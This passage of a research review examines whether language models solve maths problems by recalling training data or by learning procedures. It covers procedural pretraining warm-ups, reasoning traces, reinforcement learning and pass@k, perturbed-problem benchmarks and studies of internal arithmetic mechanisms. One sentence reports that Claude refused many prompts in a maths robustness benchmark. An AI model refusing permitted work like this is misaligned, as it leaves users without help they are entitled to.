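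Immediately after the warm-up, the models had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier matches as randomly initialized models did. This matching is part of what induction heads do. Chen and colleagues found that induction heads eventually form on almost any text, so having them early could speed up training without giving the model an ability it would otherwise lack.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a smaller model, with 254 million parameters, on over 100 billion tokens of text. That is more than 400 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 in the largest experiment by Lee and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 3 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

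Their warm-up used formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F" together imply "Q or P". The researchers collected 247 such rules, chained them into longer derivations and trained the model to write the next step. They compared this warm-up with warm-ups on list operations and on brackets, each with about 2.5 billion tokens.

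| Warm-up | Final perplexity | Accuracy on 17 basic language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| List operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The differences in perplexity are under 1%, much smaller than in the shorter experiments. List operations had reduced the web text Jiang and colleagues needed by 45%, but here they left no lasting gain on the 17 tasks. This suggests that much of the advantage in the shorter experiments came from learning the same things sooner. It isn't an exact replication, though, because the warm-up was over a thousand times longer and more procedural data is not always better.

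Formal derivations did have a lasting effect: the model warmed up on them reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a warm-up, and finished 10 points ahead of it. The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the gap, however, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one of the models with a warm-up reached 80%, which would have excluded any task that only the model without a warm-up learned. The tasks cover word forms, string operations, reading comprehension and combinations of simple skills, but not mathematical problem-solving. All four models had similar final scores on a standard grammar test.

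### What structure alone can explain

A model cannot learn facts about the world or English words from brackets and coloured grids. The researchers also discarded the token embeddings between the warm-up and ordinary text, so the model could not carry over the meanings of particular symbols. It still learned from text more efficiently after the warm-up. Together with the failure of shuffled sequences, this is strong evidence that some of what a model gains from data comes from structure alone. Retrieval can't explain that gain, because the warm-up contained nothing the model could retrieve for the later tasks.

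The argument applies to only part of what a model does with a maths problem. A bracket sequence can teach a model to look back for an unmatched symbol, but not the formula for a slope. The 2024 study concerns procedural knowledge such as how to calculate a slope, which a model would have to get from formulas, code or worked examples. A warm-up might help the model learn the formula from fewer documents, and better attention might help it use the right coordinates in the calculation.

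The same abilities could equally support retrieval. A model that recalls 47 − 28 = 19 still has to find the two numbers in the question and put the result in the right place, and better copying and matching would help with that. Lower perplexity on web text could also come from learning facts faster just as easily as from learning methods faster. These experiments show that structure can be useful without content, but they don't show how a finished model produces any particular step.

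Code is closer to worked mathematics, but the controlled pretraining studies did not test whether code taught the models a particular method. A more direct experiment would train several models on the same text, adding a different set of documents for each. One set could show how to find a slope using a limited range of numbers, and another could state the same subtractions and divisions without connecting them to slopes. If only the first set helped with slope questions that used new numbers, the model trained on it would have learned the method rather than the results.

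Model size would also be a problem for this experiment. Even the 7-billion-parameter model in the 2024 study needed simplified questions, and the largest model in any of the pretraining experiments covered here has 3 billion parameters. Smaller models may fail at multi-step problems whatever data they are trained on, which is one reason researchers rely on perplexity and short diagnostic tasks. Frontier models also train on trillions of tokens that already include much code, tables and nested markup, so a separate warm-up may add much less.

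## Worked reasoning traces and what later training adds

The 2024 study traced completions to pretraining documents and left out the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. Since then, developers have put worked solutions, many of them written by other language models, into earlier stages of training. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents this change for an open model with 3 billion parameters. The first 6 trillion training tokens included no question-and-answer data, but it made up 30% of the next trillion and 70% of the last trillion. Other developers add reasoning traces in mid-training, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run that uses selected data.

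Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct answers. No corpus contains this text. When a recent model calculates a slope, its completion may therefore depend on web pages, on synthetic solutions with the same layout, and on the model's own earlier attempts.

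### Single facts and chains of facts

A worked solution can teach a model the results of individual steps, how to link them, or both. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a task in which the model starts in one state, follows a list of moves and must name the state it reaches. The training data includes every fact about a single move on its own, but only some of these facts also appear inside reasoning traces.

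A small version has three states and two moves:

| Starting state | Red leads to | Blue leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | C |

Suppose the training data includes the step from C to A along red only as a separate fact, never in a trace. Of the 12 two-move problems, 8 don't use this fact and can supply traces. For example, starting at A and following red then blue gives the trace "B, A". The other 4 are test problems, such as starting at B and following red twice, which gives "C, A".

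A correct answer to this problem combines a retrieved step with a learned procedure, as a slope calculation might.

Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a version with 64 states and 8 moves. Mixtures of single facts and traces worked better on the test problems than either alone. The best share of single facts generally rose with chain length. It generally fell as the researchers withheld more facts from the traces, although in some settings several mixtures did about equally well.

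They also derived this pattern mathematically for a simplified model that has only begun to learn. Let β be the weight on single facts in training, p the share of facts that traces may use, and L the number of steps in a chain. The improvement on withheld facts at later steps is then roughly proportional to

β(1 − β)[β + (1 − β)/(pL)]

The factor β appears because the model can learn the withheld facts only from single-fact examples, and the factor 1 − β appears because it can learn the later steps only from traces. The bracket measures how well the model has learned the facts that do appear in traces, which it needs to learn from those later steps. The first step of a trace helps teach these facts but contributes only 1/L of the trace's loss, so with longer chains the model relies more on single-fact examples to learn them.

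If traces may use half the facts, the best β is 0.50 for two-step chains and 0.58 for four-step chains. It never exceeds two thirds, however long the chains are, so the predicted effect is modest.

The researchers found a similar pattern in English, with a 12-million-parameter model and 1,024 invented facts about how 32 people are related, such as who assesses or trains whom. Mixtures again did best on questions that required a withheld fact, and the best mixture for questions with four links had more single facts than the best for questions with two or three.

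### Reasoning data mixed with ordinary maths text

Huang and colleagues then trained 150-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of real maths text, a mix of web pages from FineMath and worked solutions from the MathLake dataset. They measured the models' loss on reference solutions to GSM8K problems.

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
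| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The worked solutions contained only 277 million tokens, so training went through them about 7 times in the 20% mixture and 36 times when they were the only data. The very high loss at 100% mostly reflects this repetition. FineMath's web pages about maths also include explanations and worked examples, not just single facts. The experiment supports mixing the two kinds of text but does not test the theory's explanation for why mixing helps. Part of the gain may also come from learning the layout of GSM8K solutions, because the researchers measured the probability of reference solutions rather than the accuracy of the model's own solutions.

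Introducing the worked solutions later did not help. With their overall share fixed at 20%, the loss was 1.744 when they were present from the start, 1.771 when they were introduced after 40% of training, and 2.411 when they were introduced after 80%. In the last case, the model trained only on worked solutions from then on, so their concentration changed along with their timing.

### Reasoning data in pretraining or in fine-tuning

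A developer could instead save reasoning data for fine-tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works as well, using models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The baseline was trained only on a general corpus, which already included maths and code. For three other models, the researchers replaced 20% of the corpus with reasoning data in question-and-answer form. One model was trained on a small set of high-quality examples with long traces, another on a large, varied set of 336 billion tokens, and the third on a combination of both.

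The large set raised the average maths score after pretraining from 47.2 to 75.6, while the small set raised it to 52.6. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the small, high-quality set. The scores below are averages over maths, science, code and instruction following.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9 |
| None, but twice as much fine-tuning data | 34.0 |
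| Small, high-quality set | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues compare the doubled fine-tuning with a lower baseline score of 26.6, but that appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. Even with the higher baseline, extra fine-tuning did not raise the score to the level of any model trained on reasoning data earlier.

However, the amounts of data were far from equal. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. The standard fine-tuning run used 4.8 million examples, so a doubled run would match that total only if its examples averaged about 21,000 tokens each. The comparison shows that a large amount of reasoning data in pretraining helps more than a much smaller addition in fine-tuning, but not how much of the advantage comes from timing.

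After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9 for the baseline. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school math competition, it scored 45.2% and the baseline scored 12.3%. Category averages reported by Akter and colleagues give overall averages of about 56.9 and 36.1 on the same eight benchmarks before reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore lasted through this final stage but narrowed slightly, from about 21 points to about 19, although the paper says that it widens at every stage of later training.

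The kind of data affected fine-tuning differently. Doubling the amount of varied, mixed-quality data left the average score almost unchanged and lowered the maths score from 28.4 to 23.5. Restricting the data to examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens raised the maths score to 61.0. Long answers may contain more reasoning, but they also match the answer length that hard problems need.

Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of solved problems can teach a model methods, expose it to reworded test questions, and familiarize it with the expected format. These benchmark averages don't separate the three effects.

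### Where the word "wait" comes from

A single habit is easier to follow through training than a general ability. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step, and some researchers take the word's growing use during reinforcement learning as a sign that the model is discovering how to check its own work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in text sampled from open models at different points in training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they counted it in the model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

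| Stage of Olmo 3 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After reinforcement learning from the base model | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The word became a hundred times more frequent during mid-training, when Olmo 3's developers added reasoning traces. The timing suggests that the traces caused the increase, although Kou and colleagues did not retrain the model without them to check.

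Reinforcement learning rarely led models to write "wait" if their base models almost never did. The researchers examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from such bases. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model wrote it 4 times in 2.4 million tokens after its accuracy had risen from 10.8% to 91.4%. Fine-tuning such bases on reasoning traces had a different effect, with 13 of 14 models picking up the word. The remaining model began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

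Reinforcement learning can remove a habit that a model picked up in earlier training. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never wrote the word in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

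Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed "wait" by favouring shorter answers. To check this, the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished answers. The frequency of "wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01.

The outcome depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model. The released Olmo 3 recipe multiplied the model's inherited use of "wait", but Kou and colleagues' recipe slightly reduced it when applied to the same base model. The transplant experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can remove a habit that fine-tuning has just added, but does not establish that it usually does.

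Later training can also change when a model writes "wait". Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error. After an error, the base model wrote "wait" within two sentences 47.1% of the time, and the model trained by reinforcement learning did so 73.7% of the time. After correct steps, the rate rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. The base model had already learned to write "wait" from its training data, and reinforcement learning increased this mainly after mistakes.

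These results don't measure reflection itself, since a model can check a step without writing "wait". But they show that the surface of a reasoning trace can be misleading evidence of where an ability came from. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a model trained on a stronger model's traces can pick up its formatting, expressions of doubt and stopping habits, as well as its answers.

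### Hard maths, easy code and second attempts

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies EK-FAC, the method of the 2024 study, to fine-tuning examples. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems with long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then estimated how much each example contributed to correct answers in maths and code.

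Hard maths problems had high scores for both maths and code. For code, the easier programming problems contributed most. The researchers suggest that maths already supplies the logic, so programming examples help mainly by showing clear structure and syntax. However, they considered only examples with positive scores, so their results can't show whether a kind of data helps on balance.

To test the scores, they replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, keeping the dataset the same size. They also tried the opposite change.

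| Fine-tuning data for the 7B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder maths, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier maths, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The recommended mixture did best on every test. But each AIME has only 30 questions, so the doubling from 10% to 20% is a gain of three questions. The opposite mixture also beat the original on both AIMEs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the recommended mixture scored 23.0% on AIME 2024 and the opposite one scored 20.0%, while both scored 23.3% on AIME 2025. The larger drop in coding scores with hard programming problems is somewhat better evidence, because the coding benchmark has about 400 problems.

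The researchers also studied sentences devoted to finding another approach after a trace has already reached the right answer. These sentences, which others have called overthinking, raised the influence scores. When the researchers cut them from the training data, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on the coding benchmark. The cuts also shortened the traces, so the loss may come partly from having less text to learn from. The researchers did not compare these cuts with cuts of the same length elsewhere in the traces.

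Connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore" were among the most influential single tokens in maths traces, while headings and syntax stood out in code. The connecting words may mark important turns in an argument, but they are also choices of style.

### The case that reinforcement learning draws out existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each sample is correct with probability s, then

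pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@128 of about 92%, which is its chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate on a single attempt from 2% to 60%, the model becomes much more reliable on a problem it could already sometimes solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this measure to argue that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models matched or overtook them when both were given many. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training went on. But fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces could add new patterns of reasoning.

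*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. The researchers found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 solutions per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. Longer training did bring a modest improvement in another experiment, raising accuracy from an apparent plateau of 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps.

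The training method helps explain the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempts provides nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems a model stops being able to solve during training are mostly those whose correct solutions are rare but still possible to sample.

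Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because it usually counts only final answers. A model that makes 64 attempts at a primary-school maths problem may reach the right number once through faulty steps. The measure is also a poor guide to usefulness, since someone with a new problem may have no way to pick out the one correct solution in 64.

### Controlled evidence for new ability

It is hard to tell whether later training has given an ordinary model a new ability, because nobody knows everything its pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step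 was right.

Reinforcement learning improved single attempts on problems of this length but did not raise pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42%. Training on problems that were already easy or far too hard did not reliably have this effect.

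These gains can't come from retrieving complete solutions, because pretraining contained no problem with more than 10 operations and the model saw only its own solutions during reinforcement learning. The model could still have memorized the results of individual sums, but it must have learned a way of linking them that extends to longer problems.

Zhang and colleagues also found that this depended on what pretraining had covered. They gave the model long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and only the simplest two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the longer reasoning over to it. When it made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, the longer reasoning did carry over, even to problems with 20 operations.

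The two sides may therefore be describing different tasks. School maths is so common in pretraining that a base model can usually solve a problem given enough attempts, so later training has little to improve at high k. Longer problems of an unfamiliar kind leave more room for improvement, provided the model already knows the basic operations.

### Learning to combine skills

Other studies test whether a model that has learned separate skills can learn to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Reinforcement learning on these pairs, rather than on single problems, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After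 training, the models could handle more numbers than before and arrange the operations in ways they had not practised, although some deeply nested arrangements remained difficult.

Results are worse when training contains no problems that combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but rarely solved problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that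 reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on those skills alone was not always enough for the combined tasks. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding for pretraining, where a model that had seen every fact still needed traces to learn how to chain them.

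### Chess as a test of both views

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's choices. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on traces that list possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Because each puzzle has a known best move, they could compare the probability of that move before and after reinforcement learning.

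On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on other hard puzzles, which helps explain why accuracy on single attempts rose while pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models.

Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent beforehand. But a move with a probability of 5% would appear at least once in 16 samples about 56% of the time. The model therefore already had many of these moves if new ability is defined by pass@k, but learned them if it is defined by the model's usual play. Part of the disagreement over reinforcement learning comes from this choice of definition.

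Models with a lower pretraining loss on human games also did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model when they started reinforcement learning on maths at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. They did not vary which documents the model was trained on, so the result shows that more pretraining helps later learning but not which text is responsible.

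## Tests on finished models: altered problems and internal mechanisms

Researchers can also look for signs of recall in a finished model without knowing anything about its training data. They can alter a familiar problem and see whether the model still solves it, or examine the model's internal calculations to find out how it arrives at a number.

### What an altered problem can show

The line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) has a slope of −1. Changing 47 to 48 makes the slope −20/19. A model that had memorized the original question might still answer −1, while a model that had learned the method should get the new answer. Rewording the question without changing the points leaves the answer at −1, but a model that depended on the exact text might no longer get it right.

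*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes both kinds of edit. The researchers needed them because models could sometimes answer primary-school maths problems without a reasoning trace. They couldn't tell from scores on the original problems whether the models had worked out the answers internally or memorized them from contaminated training data.

If a model solves an altered problem, it probably did not recall the complete answer, but it could still have recalled the steps. Failure is harder to interpret because the altered problem may be more difficult or less clear than the original.

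### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4 and three other models on them. In one task, the models had to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 47 + 28 is 76 rather than 75, because 7 + 8 makes one nine with six left over.

A model might fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To check, the researchers asked an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

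| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | New rule | Easier question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
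| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is little better than guessing. GPT-4 usually answered the easier questions correctly, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the losses. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but often rely on narrow procedures that work only under the usual rules. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%), which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%).

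These results don't show that GPT-4 had memorized two-digit sums. A person who adds column by column also relies on remembered results such as 7 + 8 = 15, and many of these change in base 9. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, but 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow decline in base 10 accuracy to memorization. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have read most of them. It more likely memorized the one-digit sums and learned how to combine them.

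GPT-4 could also adapt its method. Its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. The examples could show how carrying works and supply some of the one-digit sums, but they could not contain the answers to 1,000 test questions.

### Changing numbers and stories

Other tests keep the usual rules and change only the details of a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

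*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeats the test on 20 of the models. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight, and the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and 100 original problems are too few to detect small drops reliably.

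Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant clause to each problem, which cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) attributes most of this drop to ambiguity about whether the clauses matter. The original clauses were not public, so the paper used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, which produced almost the same drop. Another model judged only 117 of them clearly irrelevant. A typical rejected clause was that the bags in the problem had held 8 kilograms each the previous season, which a reader might reasonably think mattered.

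With only the 117 clearly irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o, so better models can't explain the difference. But the clauses were selected by a model, which may have mostly picked ones that are easy for language models to ignore. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a real drop of a few points.

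Rewriting the story changes more of the text. For example, the problem about Natalia's clips could keep its arithmetic but be about two fleets of ships. *DIMSUM* (2025) describes a procedure that replaces the people, objects and actions in harder GSM8K problems with counterparts from an unrelated setting.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses 214 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the story and quantities change but the same mathematical expression solves both problems. The researchers tested separately whether models could solve a problem, state its general expression and apply that expression to the new problem. The models' ability to apply the expression declined in more than one model family. Final answers alone don't show whether a model failed to find the method or failed to carry it out.

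*GSM-SEM* (2026) reports larger losses. Its researchers changed the meaning of problems from GSM8K and two altered versions of it, then had people check the results. Accuracy fell by about 28% on average across 14 models at the strictest setting. Memorized answers would no longer help, so contamination may have inflated the original scores. But changing a problem's meaning can also make it harder, so recall may account for only part of the drop.

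The best recent models remain accurate under many alterations. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed transformations to the text of maths problems. The leading commercial models were mostly resilient, although Claude refused many of the prompts. All five open-weight models lost accuracy. The paper attributes some of these losses to the way altered text breaks into tokens and to the long reasoning needed to decode it. Both could lower a model's accuracy even if it has learned the right method.

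### Using a remembered method where it doesn't apply

If both points in a slope question have an x-coordinate of 74, the usual formula divides by zero. A model that has memorized the formula but not when it applies might use it anyway. That error would come from memorizing a procedure rather than an answer.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports such errors in more difficult maths. Twelve experts altered problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. In the harder version, the original solution method no longer worked. All 18 models, including reasoning models such as o1-mini, scored 10% to 25% lower on this version. In some failures, the models used techniques from their training without checking whether they still applied.

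In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues made small changes to the conditions of primary-school problems. Changing a single phrase could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, by 60%.

Such models could pass a test that changes only the numbers, because the familiar method still works. Passing shows that a model can apply a method to new numbers, but not that it can identify when that method is appropriate. The influence scores in the 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues have the same limitation, since none of the study's slope questions required a different method.

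### How models calculate small sums

Tests with altered problems examine only what a model writes. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) instead studied the calculations inside four models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. One of the models was GPT-J, whose accuracy on multiplication had depended strongly on how common the numbers were.

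To find the components that mattered, the researchers ran a model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded one component's output. They inserted that output while the model processed the first prompt and measured how the probabilities of 158 and 38 changed. A large change meant the component was important to the calculation.

In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads were important for arithmetic, and each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the final position. The middle and later MLP layers then produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

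Most of these neurons follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or lies in a certain range. Each rule has only a small effect, and the model outputs the number that the rules together support most.

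An invented example shows how imprecise rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68. Some neurons boost results from 150 to 180, and others boost results ending in 8, because the numbers in the question end in 6 and 8. The best candidates are then 158, 168 and 178. If a third group boosts results from 140 to 165, only 158 is boosted by all three groups, so the model can reach the answer without any neuron storing the fact that 226 − 68 = 158.

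The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. To test whether the model depended on these rules, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On questions where the rule should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other questions. Switching off neurons from several relevant types had a much larger effect. In a Pythia model, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

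These findings are evidence against both a general algorithm and a complete table of answers. A complete table would need about half a million entries just for subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative result, and the broad patterns that activate the neurons don't look like individual table entries. The Pythia model had used the same kind of rules since the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, so the rules did not replace an earlier mechanism.

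The researchers defined the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons, so they may have mistaken parts of a more systematic calculation for separate heuristics. They also studied only models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, and models that read single digits might learn to add column by column. A model that writes out its steps can avoid some of these difficult calculations.

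The results reduce one doubt about the 2024 study, which left out the attention layers. If attention heads mostly copy the numbers and MLP layers calculate the answer, the study still covered the layers where the models were likely to learn small sums.

They also suggest another explanation for what Ruis and colleagues found. Any document with a subtraction whose result is between 150 and 180 could strengthen the neuron for that range. A document that states 226 − 68 = 158 would then help the model answer that question only slightly more than one that states 227 − 68 = 159. Many documents would each have a little influence on many questions, as the study found for slopes and two-step arithmetic. The study's results are therefore consistent with either a general method of subtraction or a collection of narrow rules.

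### Removing the weights that support recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested how much different abilities depend on parts of a model that also support memorization. They divided the weights of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 into components using K-FAC, the simpler approximation that EK-FAC builds on. They then ranked the components by how sharply changing each one would raise the loss, averaged over many texts.

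A component that the model uses for many texts has high average curvature. A component that helps the model recite a single passage may matter a lot for that passage but hardly at all for others, so its average curvature is low. The researchers therefore removed low-curvature components from the MLP weights in three of the model's 32 layers.

The edited model exactly completed 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages, down from 99.9% before the edit. Its perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general damage. The effects on other abilities varied widely.

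| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed maths performance more than factual recall. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model went wrong only in the final addition. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same explanation, correctly calculated 80 and 160, and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, and the edited model answered 220.

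Consistent with this example, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on a set of maths exam questions and stayed at about 26% on a set of computer science questions. But these scores are low to begin with, and not every maths completion resembled the original as closely as the one about sheep.

The good results for logic also need careful interpretation, because accuracy can improve without better reasoning when there are only two possible answers. The researchers present one Boolean problem as an example of improved reasoning because the edited model got it right and the original did not. Yet both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and the edited model reached the right answer only because it then joined the two parts with "and" rather than "or".

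Low curvature indicates that few texts use a component, not that the component stores a memory. The results for facts show this. The model must recall both common and rare facts, yet the edit had little effect on some common types, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on the rarest types, such as the head of a company, fell by 78%. The table therefore doesn't show that the model had memorized its sums.

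Merullo and colleagues accept that arithmetic could depend on narrow components either because the model memorized the sums or because exact calculation requires delicate mechanisms that the model uses for few other texts. They cite research suggesting that language models add numbers using trigonometry, which would be precise but might be as easy to damage as memorized sums.

### Methods that rest on memorized steps

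Both studies of internal mechanisms make it harder to classify a whole solution as either recall or procedure. In the sheep problem, the model has to choose the operations, put them in order and calculate each result. In that example, the edit damaged the model's ability to calculate but not its ability to choose and order the operations. A model could learn how to order the operations from many worked solutions and still get the results from memorized sums or from narrow rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found.

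People combine memory and method in a similar way when they do long multiplication with a memorized times table. Only part of the calculation is recall, since they can multiply numbers they have never seen together. But they would struggle in base 9, as GPT-4 did, until they had learned some of the new table.

This also limits what can be concluded from the 2024 influence scores, because each score covers a whole completion. The high-ranking procedural documents may explain how the model learned to organize the solution, but not how it learned that 47 − 28 = 19. Scoring the tokens of each arithmetic result separately would better test whether these two abilities depend on different documents.

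### Proofs of open conjectures

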